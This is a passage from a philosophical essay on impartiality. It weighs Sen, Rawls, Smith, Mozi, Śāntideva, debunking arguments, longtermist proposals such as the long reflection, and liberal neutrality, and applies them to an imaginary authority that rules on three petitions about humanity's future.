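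Some people don't regard this as a fault. Before the invasion of Afghanistan, the Taliban proposed that a group of Islamic clerics should try Osama bin Laden. They did not deny, at least in principle, that the judges should be impartial, but they wanted every judge to accept the same religious code. The elders of the closed community might similarly promise the authority that they would give a perfectly fair hearing to any child who asked to leave, provided that only believers sat on the panel.

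### A group that its own decision creates

The remaining fault Sen identifies, inclusionary incoherence, arises when a decision changes who belongs to the group that is supposed to make it. He imagines two sets of institutions. A would lead to a population of 5 million, and B to the same 5 million plus another million. If all 6 million deliberate behind the veil and choose A, a million of the deliberators never exist. If the 5 million deliberate and choose B, a million people will live under institutions they had no part in choosing.

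Some invented welfare scores show how serious this can be. Let 0 be a life neither better nor worse than never existing, though many philosophers doubt that anyone can make this comparison. Suppose each group picks the institutions with the higher average score, as Harsanyi's observer would. In one case, the extra million would lead good lives but leave slightly less for everyone else. In the other, the extra million would be miserable servants who make everyone else richer.

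| Case and institutions | Score of each of the 5 million | Score of each of the extra million | Average if 5 million deliberate | Average if 6 million deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good extra lives, A | 8 | 0 (never exist) | 8 | 6.67 |
| Good extra lives, B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.83 |
| Miserable extra lives, A | 7 | 0 (never exist) | 7 | 5.83 |
| Miserable extra lives, B | 8 | −6 | 8 | 5.67 |

When the extra lives are good, 5 million deliberators choose A and 6 million choose B. Each choice is consistent, because it produces the population that the group assumed, but the two choices contradict each other. When the extra lives are miserable, 5 million deliberators choose B, which adds a million people, and 6 million choose A, which removes a million. Whichever group we begin with then turns out to be the wrong one, because its choice produces a different population from the one it assumed.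 Choosers who looked only at the worst position, as Rawls's do, would make the same four choices.

Rawls had denied that the original position is an assembly of everyone who might ever live. Riley similarly replies that we can ask how the present generation would reason behind the veil without giving every possible person a voice. This removes the incoherence, but if the present generation is the 5 million, it will choose to create the servants and so neglect the people its decision harms most.

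A follower of Rawls can do better by having the parties choose principles rather than populations. If they agree that nobody may be born into servitude, the principle protects whoever turns out to exist, and it rules out B when the extra lives are miserable. It doesn't help when the extra lives are good, because then nobody is badly off under either arrangement, and the only question is whether a million more good lives are worth a small loss to everyone else.

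Sen claims that Smith's spectator avoids the incoherence because she watches the group from outside. He admits that she would still find it very hard to decide how many people there should be. The authority is in the same position. The descendants in the third petition will exist, more or less, whatever it decides, so it can ask someone to speak for them. The hedonists' contented minds will exist only if the petition succeeds. The authority can rule on that petition without contradicting itself, but it can't reach its ruling by consulting everyone affected, because the ruling determines who they will be.

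### Whether Smith's spectator escapes his own society

Sen relies on Smith to show that an open procedure is possible. Smith wrote that we can judge our own conduct only by viewing it "with the eyes of other people", and Sen takes these people to include members of distant societies. David Golemboski, in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018), thinks Smith's theory does not allow this. Smith compared society to a mirror, because a man who grew up alone could no more judge his character than see his face. So when he does join society, the impartial spectator he imagines approves of whatever his neighbours taught him to approve of.

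Like Ben-Moshe, Golemboski uses slavery as an example. A slave in Virginia before the Civil War refuses to work, his owner punishes him, and a local spectator who favours neither man personally might still side with the owner. Golemboski also turns the case of infanticide against Sen. Smith condemned the practice, but he blamed custom for misleading the Athenian philosophers about it. If so, the spectators they imagined did not correct them.

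Golemboski considers two ways of defending the spectator and rejects both. In the first, the spectator might hold a society to its own values. For example, people who condemn abortion in the name of human dignity would have to reconsider the death penalty. Such criticism can be powerful, but it fails where a society's values conflict with each other, or where the injustice is itself one of those values. The second is Fonna Forman-Barzilai's suggestion that the spectator receives some insight from God, since Smith calls him a "demigod". Golemboski answers that we might then just as well ask what God would think.

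His own amendment is that one person can learn several moral outlooks, including some from outside her society, and draw on all of them when she imagines the spectator. This is plausible, since some people grow up with two cultures. But she has to learn the other outlooks from people who hold them, because the experiments on couples suggest that imagining what others think adds little without asking them. She also needs some way to decide which outlook to follow when they conflict.

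Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, agree that Sen interprets Smith loosely, but they think Sen's theory does not need the stricter reading. Smith called the imagined judge the "man within" and contrasted him with the "man without", the actual spectator who praises or blames us. Sen's spectators are the second kind, real people taking part in public discussion. Golemboski's objection therefore counts much less against an authority that invites outsiders to take part than against one that only imagines what they would think.

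It is still unclear why hearing outsiders should change anyone's mind. The political scientist Ian Shapiro asked why people would become more impartial if neither self-interest nor coercion pushed them to. Bréban and Gilardone find an answer in Smith's account of sympathy. We want other people to share our feelings, so we moderate those feelings until others can go along with them. Strangers sympathize less readily than friends do, so we moderate our feelings more in their company. But this works only if we care what the strangers think. Slaveholders wanted the good opinion of other slaveholders, and most of them resented what abolitionists thought of them.

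### Rawls's defenders and the limits of openness

Riley grants that an outsider's views may help to block local prejudice in a particular case, but sees no objection here to Rawls, whose model is meant to emphasise impartiality. Benjamin Elmore (2025) defends Rawls more fully in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*. He argues that Rawls's theory as a whole has plenty of room for open impartiality. The original position is part of a method that also includes public reason (the reasons citizens can offer each other on basic political questions) and reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit. Someone who learns from another country's experience that women govern well can revise what she took to be a general fact, and then consult the original position again.

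This makes the disagreement much narrower, because Sen had already said that reflective equilibrium is not restricted to local views and that Rawls himself was not at all parochial. Sen objected that the procedure doesn't guarantee outsiders a hearing. Elmore shows that Rawls permits open scrutiny, while Sen wants to require it. The difference matters when people don't see that they lack such scrutiny. An Athenian, for example, could have brought all his principles and judgments into perfect balance while still accepting infanticide.

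Even a guaranteed hearing might not produce a verdict. As Mei explains in *Are Reasons Enough?*, Sen wants to combine what people see from many positions into a "view of no one in particular". The sun and the moon, for example, look about the same size to anyone on earth, but would not from the moon. Astronomers can combine these views because they can explain why each body appears as it does from each place. Mei doubts that ethical and religious convictions combine so easily, because they get their meaning from a whole way of life and may lose it when somebody restates them as reasons for outsiders. The elders could agree to every sentence in a joint declaration and still be just as opposed to letting the children go.

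Sen does not expect complete agreement. He thinks people can agree to end slavery or famine while still disagreeing about inheritance or copyright. Such partial agreement would be enough to reject the third group's petition, but probably not to decide the other two.

### The charge that impartiality is a Western custom

An elder could accept that the authority had listened to the whole world and still ask why the whole world should count equally. Benhabib complained that theorists had taken one sort of person as the model for everyone, whereas the elder objects to wanting rules that cover everyone at all. On this view, people in modern Western societies happen to have acquired a taste for treating strangers and relatives alike, and they mistake it for a demand of reason.

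The most ambitious evidence for this comes from Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich, in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019). They propose that the medieval Western Church changed how Europeans think by changing whom they could marry. The Church banned marriage between cousins, at times even very distant ones, and opposed polygamy. Over centuries, clans broke up into small households, and people came to depend more on non-relatives.

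To test this, the researchers built an index of how intensive kinship had traditionally been in each population, using anthropological records of practices such as cousin marriage, polygamy and living with extended family. They also counted how many centuries each population had spent under the Western Church, and compared both measures with 24 psychological outcomes, including individualism, conformity, and trust in strangers relative to trust in family and acquaintances. Countries with more centuries under the Church, or with weaker kinship institutions, scored higher on individualism and on fairness and trust towards strangers. They found the same pattern among regions within European countries, and among the adult children of immigrants to Europe, compared by their parents' origins.

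One of the outcomes came from a question that Fons Trompenaars and his colleagues put to managers. You are in a car with a close friend who is speeding and hits a pedestrian. There are no other witnesses, and his lawyer says that your testimony that he was driving within the limit may save him. Over nine in ten managers in Canada, Switzerland and the United States thought that the friend had little or no right to expect this, compared with fewer than four in ten in Venezuela, Nepal and South Korea.

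Nobody can assign populations to a church at random, so some other difference between populations may explain part of the pattern. The comparisons within countries and among immigrants' children make this less likely but don't rule it out. Neighbouring regions also share much of their history, so they aren't fully independent cases.

Even if the history is right, most of the outcomes don't measure moral impartiality. A woman may distrust strangers because strangers where she lives often cheat her, and still believe that their suffering matters as much as her own. The question about the car comes closer to measuring impartiality. But a manager who would lie for his friend may think that everyone should stand by their friends, and that rule doesn't favour him over anybody else. As Hooker's distinction implies, someone can assess rules impartially and endorse one that tells people to act partially.

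Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden measured concern for strangers more directly in *Universalism: Global Evidence* (2025). They surveyed representative samples totaling about 64,000 people in 60 countries, and asked them to divide hypothetical sums of money between a member of a group they belonged to and a stranger from outside it. A more equal split counted as more universalist. Universalism differed greatly between countries, but also within them, so it would be a mistake to describe it as something that Westerners have and other people lack.

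The survey involved no real money, and people may have guessed that one recipient needed the money more. Respondents were also saying how they would give, not how a judge should rule. Someone might give everything to a neighbour and still be outraged if a court favoured the neighbour in a lawsuit.

### Impartial care in China, India and the ancient Mediterranean

The Carnegie Council's review of Sen's *The Idea of Justice* mentions his long dispute with relativists about the supposedly Western origin of scientific rationality and human rights. In *The Argumentative Indian*, Sen pointed out that the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious toleration in India in the 1590s, shortly before the Inquisition had Giordano Bruno burned in Rome. Doctrines of impartial concern are much older than Akbar and Bruno.

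Mozi, who taught in China in the fifth century BCE, blamed wars, feuds and robbery on people's partiality to their own states, families and selves. He recommended *jian ai*, usually translated as impartial or inclusive care, which means regarding other people's states and families as one's own. He argued that nobody who regarded them this way would attack them. Mozi answered critics who called this impractical by describing a man leaving for a battle from which he may not return. The man can entrust his parents, wife and children to a friend who practises impartial care, or to one who says he could not possibly look after another man's family as he does his own. Mozi thought that even a critic of impartial care would choose the first friend.

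The soldier probably would choose the impartial friend, but he has only two extreme candidates. Most people would be happy with a friend who put his own children first and still kept his promise to feed theirs. And the story shows at most that the soldier wants *other* people to be impartial, which a thoroughly selfish man could also want.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, replied that impartial care amounts to denying one's father. He asked whether a follower of Mozi really believed that a man loves his brother's child no more than his neighbour's baby. Confucians held that people learn to care at home and then extend that care, in weaker forms, to neighbours and strangers. Mencius thought concern should reach beyond the family, since he also said that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would be alarmed. Confucius had faced a question like the one about the speeding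 friend when a governor boasted to him of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that where he came from, fathers and sons covered for each other, and that this was uprightness.

The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva, who lived around the eighth century CE, starts from the claim that the self is unreal. He compares a person to an army, which is only many soldiers. If no lasting self owns my pain, being mine can't be what makes it bad, and whatever makes it worth preventing applies to everybody else's pain as well. An opponent objects that other people's pain doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva asks why he then guards against his own future pain, which doesn't hurt him now either. The argument shows only that we should treat our own and other people's pain alike, so a sceptic could accept it and conclude that nobody's pain matters.

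Śāntideva also taught an exercise called the exchange of self and other. The meditator imagines being someone of lower rank and looks back at himself with that person's resentment, noticing that he is honoured and rests while others do the chores. The experiments on imagining other people's thoughts don't count against this exercise, because it is meant to weaken the meditator's conceit, not to help him predict anyone's opinions.

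Zeno, who came from Cyprus, founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE. The Stoics held that all human beings share in reason and are therefore citizens of a single community. Hierocles, a later Stoic, pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles containing their family, then more distant relatives, fellow citizens and finally the whole human race. He advised people to keep drawing the outer circles inwards, for example by calling their cousins brothers. Hierocles was European, but he wrote centuries before the medieval Church could have changed family structure.

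These texts refute the claim that only modern Westerners have thought of impartiality, but they don't show that most people in ancient China or India agreed with it. Mozi and Śāntideva were criticising the way people around them lived, and Mozi's school had disappeared within a few centuries. The texts are therefore compatible with the surveys, since a society can produce a doctrine of impartial care that few people practise. The Confucian reply also shows that the elder is wrong to treat the dispute as one between the West and everyone else, because Chinese philosophers were arguing about whether a good person puts his parents before strangers long before any European could have imposed the question on them.

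### What a debunking argument must add

Even if the elder were right about the history, his conclusion wouldn't follow, for the same reason that Young could not infer "not universal" from "situated". Germ theory, for example, comes from nineteenth-century Europe but is true of infections everywhere.

To discredit a belief by explaining it, a critic needs a further premise. Guy Kahane set out the structure in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011):

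1. Some process explains why people hold the belief.
2. That process is "off-track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. So people are not justified in holding it, unless they have other grounds for it.

The elder's history supports the first premise but does not by itself establish the second. The Church did not forbid cousin marriage because it had discovered that strangers matter as much as relatives, but an accidental cause can still put people in a position to learn something. A sailor whom a storm drives onto a foreign coast may find out that the inhabitants are not monsters. Similarly, Europeans who had to trade and live with strangers may have discovered that their reasons for despising them were bad. The elder would have to show that they acquired a habit without acquiring any reasons for it. His argument would also discredit his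 own belief in loyalty to kin, which has a similar history in clans that punished disloyalty.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that evolutionary debunking arguments support impartiality. Sidgwick had found it rational to promote everyone's good equally, but also rational to put one's own good first, and he never managed to show which should take priority. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to settle the conflict by considering which of these beliefs evolution would produce. Natural selection would make us believe that we should favour ourselves, our children and people who return favours, whether or not this is true, because creatures who acted on such beliefs left more descendants. It would not favour equal concern for strangers. They therefore think we know the principle of universal benevolence through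 reason, an ability that evolved because it was useful for other things and that also lets us do advanced mathematics.

They trust a moral intuition most when it meets three conditions: it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree with it independently, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that does not track the truth. Mozi and Śāntideva help meet the second condition, since neither could have learned from Sidgwick. The third is harder to meet. The work of Schulz and his colleagues suggests that culture may explain a belief that biology cannot. The medieval Church can't explain Mozi's view, but other social conditions might. He and the Stoics lived when wars and growing states were bringing strangers together, and a doctrine of impartial care would have been useful then even if it were false.

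Kahane's "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014) grants most of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument that evolution discredits partiality but not universal benevolence, and argues that their strategy still defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires us to promote everybody's good equally, but does not tell us what is good. To get any guidance from it, they have to add something like the belief that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that did not mind injuries were less likely to survive. If evolution discredits the beliefs it explains, we lose the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence no longer gives us any guidance. If we can defend that belief in spite of its origin, a parent may be able to defend her belief that she ought to put her own child first.

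A hedonist might answer that we don't infer the badness of pain, because we feel it directly. The parent cannot say quite the same, since no sensation could show that one child's pain matters more than another's. The hedonist's answer is fairly convincing about agony, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that pleasure is the only good thing, because feeling that pleasure is good doesn't show that nothing else is.

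So the hedonist petitioners could not win by arguing that science has explained away the authority's attachment to art and achievement, because their own attachment to pleasure has at least as good an evolutionary explanation. The authority also could not overrule the religious community just by pointing out that people evolved to favour their kin. It would have to argue that family loyalty does not justify keeping the children in the community, and the elders could reply, as Mencius did, that people learn to care about strangers by first caring about their own family.

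## What impartiality can still require of those who decide which values share the future

Some philosophers expect that people will soon face decisions like those of the imaginary deciding authority. Longtermists hold that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. Two of them, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, proposed a "long reflection", a period in which people should work out which values are right before anyone commits humanity to one set. MacAskill wrote *Viatopia* (2026) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay describes the long reflection as a stable state in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good life is.

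In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because they expect superintelligent AI to do much of the thinking. He objects that AI can speed up learning but not the slower process by which people come to value different things. With AI's help, a member of the authority might go through every argument about the hedonists in an afternoon, but she might still need years among contented people before her distaste for their life changed, if it ever did.

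### Why reflection may end in bargaining

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even very long reflection would probably not bring everyone to the same values. People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a hedonist and someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want will both build hospitals. But with far better technology, the hedonist might turn people into minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires left, and the other would think most of what mattered had been lost.

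People have also done little moral reflection so far, so those who agree now may disagree after more of it. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president received a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

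MacAskill and Moorhouse add a dilemma. If some moral truths don't depend on what anybody thinks, they may be so strange that people who discovered them would not want to act on them. If there are no such truths, nothing ensures that people who start with different feelings will end up with the same values. Even two convinced hedonists might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces the most of them.

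The second half of the dilemma is more convincing than the first, because nobody can say in advance how strange the moral truth would be. But the argument is about whether people would agree closely enough to choose the *best* future, and the authority needs much less agreement than that to refuse the group that wants to punish descendants.

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade. People with ordinary moral views might turn the Milky Way into their idea of a utopia, while utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The closed religious community would be a good trading partner, because a single planet might satisfy it. The hedonists would fill any share with more minds and want a larger one. They could still trade, since a group that values only bliss and a group that values wisdom might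 agree to create minds with both. But the hedonists would accept this only if they had left out art and science to save resources rather than on principle.

Trade might also protect the descendants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each person values less than spending on herself. Everyone can be better off if all agree to contribute. People with many different values might each give up a little to stop the punishments, though none would give up enough to do it alone.

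However, the terms of a bargain depend on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree, so a bargain is not an impartial judgment. The third group could offer to give up its revenge in return for a larger share, and would then gain from having wanted revenge, or from pretending to. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats of this kind a serious danger and say they have not studied them closely. They also warn that under majority rule, most people could ban something that only a minority values highly. So somebody has to decide beforehand what the parties may bargain over, and can't base that decision on the parties' bargaining strength.

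In *Viatopia*, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as lost travellers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they are going, a society can avoid war, keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. MacAskill compares some of these aims to Rawls's primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. Not every petitioner would find the proposal as neutral as this comparison suggests, since elders who regard doubt as a temptation would not want a society that encourages everyone to reexamine their values.

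### Crary's objection to a God's-eye morality

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks that this whole way of approaching the future depends on a mistaken idea of moral judgment. She first made the argument in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time, and longtermism grew out of it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

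1. Anyone who tells people to do "the most good" has to rank outcomes by how much value they contain.
2. Effective altruists assume that a person can recognise this value from a detached position, which they call, after Sidgwick, the point of view of the universe.
3. But only someone with the right sensitivities, which people develop through experience and upbringing, can recognise values in social life.
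4. So a detached judge can't see much of what matters, and will tend to read the moral position she already favours into the world.

Crary takes the third step from a group of women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. She thinks values are objective, but people can perceive them only from a standpoint that is not neutral. Effective altruists had usually assumed such critics were repeating Bernard Williams's complaint that impartial morality threatens our deepest commitments, and had called that complaint self-indulgent. Crary objects instead that effective altruists don't know what morality requires.

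Crary illustrates the practical effect with Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine groups one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly wanted better conditions within industrial farming. Crary thinks the ratings favoured such groups because their short-term effects are easier to measure. Groups that try to change people's attitudes to animals, for example by working through churches and local markets in Black neighbourhoods, have fewer measurable short-term effects to report.

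In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary extended the argument to population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Many longtermists believe that an additional happy life makes the world better, while other philosophers think that the number of people doesn't matter in itself. Crary replies that the question of which side is right is incoherent in the abstract, so people should stop trying to answer it. She also argues that longtermists' focus on extinction makes the damage from climate change look less urgent, although it is already killing people and falls most heavily on racialised and Indigenous groups.

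Defenders of effective altruism had answered an earlier version of the complaint about measurement, known as the institutional critique. As Crary reports, Brian Berkey, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer accept that the movement has sometimes relied too much on numbers, but see no reason why it couldn't evaluate social movements too. Sebo and Singer would use history and political theory to evaluate them. Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), praises the development economists who criticised the movement, because the best of them treated the dispute as one about priorities and how to reach shared ends. Crary answers that better measures can't repair the method, since people need engaged social understanding to judge whether a movement is making a society more just. Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a sympathetic post on a widely read philosophy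 blog, instead singles out the institutional critique as decisive.

Crary is probably right that people often need experience to notice an injustice. But impartial concern allows other people to learn from those who have had that experience. Her view also makes it hard to settle disputes between people who each claim the right sensitivity, such as an elder of the closed community and a girl who has left it.

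The authority also can't avoid population ethics by calling its questions incoherent, because it has to answer the hedonists' request to create minds. Crary could advise it to stop adding up happiness and ask instead how the makers would relate to the minds they made. That is a good question to ask about someone who wants to breed contented servants, but the hedonists don't want the new minds to serve anyone, so the authority would still have to decide whether to grant their request.

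Her criticism applies less neatly to *Convergence and Compromise* than to the books she had in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which values are right, and they expect people to keep disagreeing. But they still judge a future by how much of the possible value it achieves according to the correct moral view, so they assume such a measure could exist, even if nobody ever gets to use it.

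### Restraint instead of a verdict

Many liberals would advise the authority not to judge ways of life at all. Nagel defended a version of this advice in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), based on what he called epistemological restraint. He thought a person could be justified in holding a belief but not in using it as a reason to force other people to do something. To be entitled to do that, she must be able to share all her evidence with them. If they still disagree, she must be able to explain their mistake without merely saying that they don't believe the truth. Otherwise, when she looks at her belief from outside, her appeal to its truth is only an appeal to the fact that she believes it.

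On this view, an elder's belief that people who leave the community will suffer forever can't justify locking the gate. The same restriction would apply to the authority, which probably can't explain the hedonists' supposed mistake without assuming that art and science are better.

Joseph Raz objected in *Facing Diversity* (1990) that Nagel had left no room for a belief that is good enough to hold but not good enough to act on. If I have sound reasons for a belief, it is also well supported from the outside, and if I don't, I ought to give it up even in private. It also seems wrong to demand that people share all their evidence before they act. A woman who saw someone poison a well can't share her memory with the villagers, but she may certainly stop them from drinking.

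Raz rejected government neutrality. He valued autonomy but thought that a choice between worthless options has no value, so he held that a government may help people lead good lives. According to *Toleration and the character of pluralism*, he appealed to a true moral theory to support principles that go beyond the tolerance we can expect citizens to show each other. An authority that followed Raz could refuse the hedonists if it had good enough reasons to think their way of life worthless, but it would also have to be right about this.

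Nagel gave up the epistemological argument in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) and relied instead on the moral claim that we shouldn't coerce people on grounds they could reasonably reject. But some of the earlier idea survives Raz's objection, because people do need more certainty to take risks with somebody else's life than with their own. A man may be confident enough that a mushroom is edible to eat it himself, and still be wrong to feed it to his neighbour's children. The authority takes risks for an enormous number of other people, and some of its mistakes will be permanent.

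Brian Barry's *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) combines restraint with T. M. Scanlon's idea that fair rules are those nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for rules that others could accept too. Barry saw that this was not enough, because a believer can say that it is unreasonable to reject the truth. He added a sceptical premise, that no conception of the good is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it. His critics ask why the same doubt doesn't apply to his theory, since people disagree about justice at least as much as about the good life. Barry could rightly answer that people need some common rules and don't need a common way of life, but this doesn't show that his rules are the right ones.

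*The Illusion of Moral Neutrality*, a polemic in the American religious magazine First Things, argues that nobody can answer the question "Why be neutral?" without relying on some particular good, such as social peace. This seems correct, but it only damages the position of liberals who claim to be neutral about everything. An authority can be impartial between religions because it values every believer's freedom, without being impartial about whether freedom matters.

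In *Toleration and the Goods of Conflict* (1999), MacIntyre went further. He denied that the modern state is or could be neutral between rival ideas of the good, and concluded that nobody should trust it to promote any worthwhile values, including the liberty and autonomy that liberals want it to promote. This distrust led him to defend some liberal institutions. He wanted civil liberties to limit what the state could do, and thought its pretence of neutrality was worth keeping up. Public Discourse, an American journal of political and religious commentary, draws attention to this defence of liberal institutions by their most famous critic.

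MacIntyre thought smaller communities differ from the state because their members can look for their common good together. The members need to hear from people who disagree with them, since they learn through argument what is wrong with their own views. But they may silence people whose threats or other conduct make reasonable discussion impossible. He also thought they need not tolerate Holocaust denial, but that the communities, not the state, should enforce such limits.

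The deciding authority is much more like the state MacIntyre distrusted than one of these communities, so his argument gives it a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on doubting its values. Even if the authority is right that art is better than simple pleasure, people may be safer if nobody can impose that judgment on the entire future. MacIntyre's limits on toleration are also of little use to the authority, because a village that silences a Holocaust denier leaves him his home and food, whereas a group that the authority refuses may never have anywhere to live as it wants.

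Developers of AI systems face a similar demand, because the same system answers millions of people who disagree about politics and morals. Fisher and her co-authors argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that every system favours some political viewpoints over others, partly because its training data and design already contain biases. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to single answers, to whole systems or to the range of systems that people can choose from. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that telling developers to make AI helpful, honest and harmless is not enough, and recommend principles that come from fair processes and that developers can justify publicly. Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), doubt that current training methods give a system's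 answers any legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 asks them to be even-handed on contested political questions and generally to keep their own opinions on them private. A system that answers questions can often do that, but the authority can't when it has to grant or refuse a petition.

### Five smaller aims

An authority that can't judge from no particular standpoint, or be neutral about everything, could still pursue a more modest aim. It could try to remove biases that people can name, as Friedman recommended. It could look for rules it can justify to each party. It could hear the people affected, as Young wanted, or invite the outside scrutiny that Sen called open impartiality. Or it could apply MacIntyre's test and refuse only those value systems that fail by their own standards. These aims lead to different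 rulings on the three petitions.

| Aim | Hedonist movement | Closed religious community | Group that wants revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nameable biases | No verdict, but a weaker case for refusing | No verdict, but the same strictness as for other faiths | No verdict |
| Justify the rule to each party | Admit | Admit if the children can really leave | Refuse |
| Hear those affected | No verdict, because the minds do not exist yet | Probably admit, on terms that the children help to set | Refuse if somebody speaks for the descendants |
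| Invite outside scrutiny | Critics disagree | Probably admit, with conditions | Refuse |
| Refute by its own standards | Admit | Admit if its doctrine explains away every failure | Refuse only if the group contradicts itself |

Removing a bias rids the authority of a bad reason for its ruling without supplying a good one, but it can still matter a great deal to the hedonists. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who may just prefer things as they are. Suppose the contented minds already existed, and a reformer asked permission to give them ambition, along with the disappointment it brings. If the authority would refuse him too, it should suspect that it only dislikes change. If it would agree, it has passed the test, but it still doesn't know whether its preference for ambition is a bias or an insight.

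This method needs no one's cooperation, so it works even for people who are absent or won't talk. For example, the authority can ask whether it would accept for its neighbours a harm it is willing to accept for people born in a thousand years. But someone has to recognise the bias first, and few English judges in 1900 would have recognised hostility to homosexuals as one. Later judges and legislators could change the law, though too late to help the men who had died in the meantime. If the authority divides up the future permanently, people who discover its biases afterwards won't be able to change the division.

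The test of reasonable rejection compares the complaints that people would have under different rules. It clearly rules out the third group's demand, since someone punished for an ancestor's crime has a much stronger complaint than someone denied revenge. It also favours a child who can't leave the religious community over an elder who wants her to stay. The elder may reply that she will suffer forever if she leaves, and that no earthly complaint could outweigh this. The authority can answer that he may try to persuade her but not confine her, because she would be the one harmed if he were wrong. He may never accept this, and the authority then has to say that his rejection of the rule is unreasonable, which relies on its own judgment of what is reasonable.

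The test admits the hedonists because nobody has a strong complaint against them. On Scanlon's theory, people can object to a rule only because of what it does to somebody, so "What a waste!" doesn't count as an objection. But this makes the test unreliable for minds that don't exist yet. If the makers of a contented mind had designed it to want more from life, a different mind would have existed, so the contented mind can't complain that they made it worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about digital minds that serve others willingly and even enjoy it. Such minds would have no complaint either, so a rule that forbids only what somebody could complain about would let people create any number of them.

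Hearing those affected gives the authority facts, but it still has to decide what to do about them. Hearings also favour those who can speak. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mistreated groups achieved much past moral progress by protesting on their own behalf, but chickens can't protest, though humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. The hedonists' minds could speak once they existed, and would all say they were glad to be alive. That would be good evidence that they were happy, but the authority already knew they would be.

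Some parties may refuse to take part. If the elders refuse to send anyone to the hearing and the authority treats their petition as withdrawn, the children, who had no say in the refusal, will lose their share too. A person who won't argue with the authority still has a claim to a decent life. The authority should therefore consider the interests of people who have made no argument, though it may reasonably ignore arguments that nobody has made.

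Impartiality can still require the deciding authority to invite outside scrutiny. Outside critics are most useful when another society has tried something that insiders think impossible. Critics who know other closed communities, for example, could tell the authority which ones lasted after they began letting children leave. But a decision about everyone's future leaves hardly any outsiders, because everyone alive is human and has a stake in it. If human beings share a prejudice in favour of ambition, perhaps because ambitious ancestors left more children, no living critic will be free of it. Future people may notice the mistake, but only if the authority's ruling allows them to exist and leaves something they can still change.

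If the deciders aim to refute a value system by its own standards, a group whose petition fails gets a reason it can recognise. Suppose the third group complains that its ancestors suffered for belonging to a hated family and not for anything they had done, yet now wants to make other people suffer for belonging to a family. If its members object to what happened to their ancestors, they ought to object to their own petition. The hedonists might also change their petition if someone showed that minds with some variety in their lives feel more pleasure than minds without it.

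But people who are consistent enough can escape refutation. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare imagined a fanatical Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. The third group might likewise agree that its own children should suffer for any crimes in their family's past. Its position would then be consistent, but the descendants would be in just as much danger. The authority therefore has to be able to protect them without first refuting the people who want to hurt them.

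### Refusals and permissions that nobody can undo

MacAskill's advice to keep many futures possible looks like a way to act while these disagreements continue. It gives the authority a good reason to refuse the third petition. A later authority can still allow the punishments if refusing them was a mistake, but nobody can take them back once they have been inflicted. The authority would have this reason to refuse even if it were much less sure that the punishments are unjust.

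The case of the religious community is harder because both mistakes can be permanent. A woman who was not allowed to leave until she was sixty can't get her youth back, and if the authority breaks up the community, its way of life may die out with the last believers. The authority can reduce both risks by protecting the community's right to continue and each member's right to leave, but it can't remove them, since a community that nobody is forced to stay in may slowly empty.

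Refusing the hedonists may be hard to reverse. The authority could still create the minds later, but the movement may not last that long, and people who never hear its case can't reconsider it. Permission may be even harder to reverse, because a later authority that decided the minds were a mistake could not get rid of them without killing an enormous number of happy creatures who had done nothing wrong. It could stop the hedonists from making more, but the resources already in use would be unavailable for anything else as long as the minds lived.

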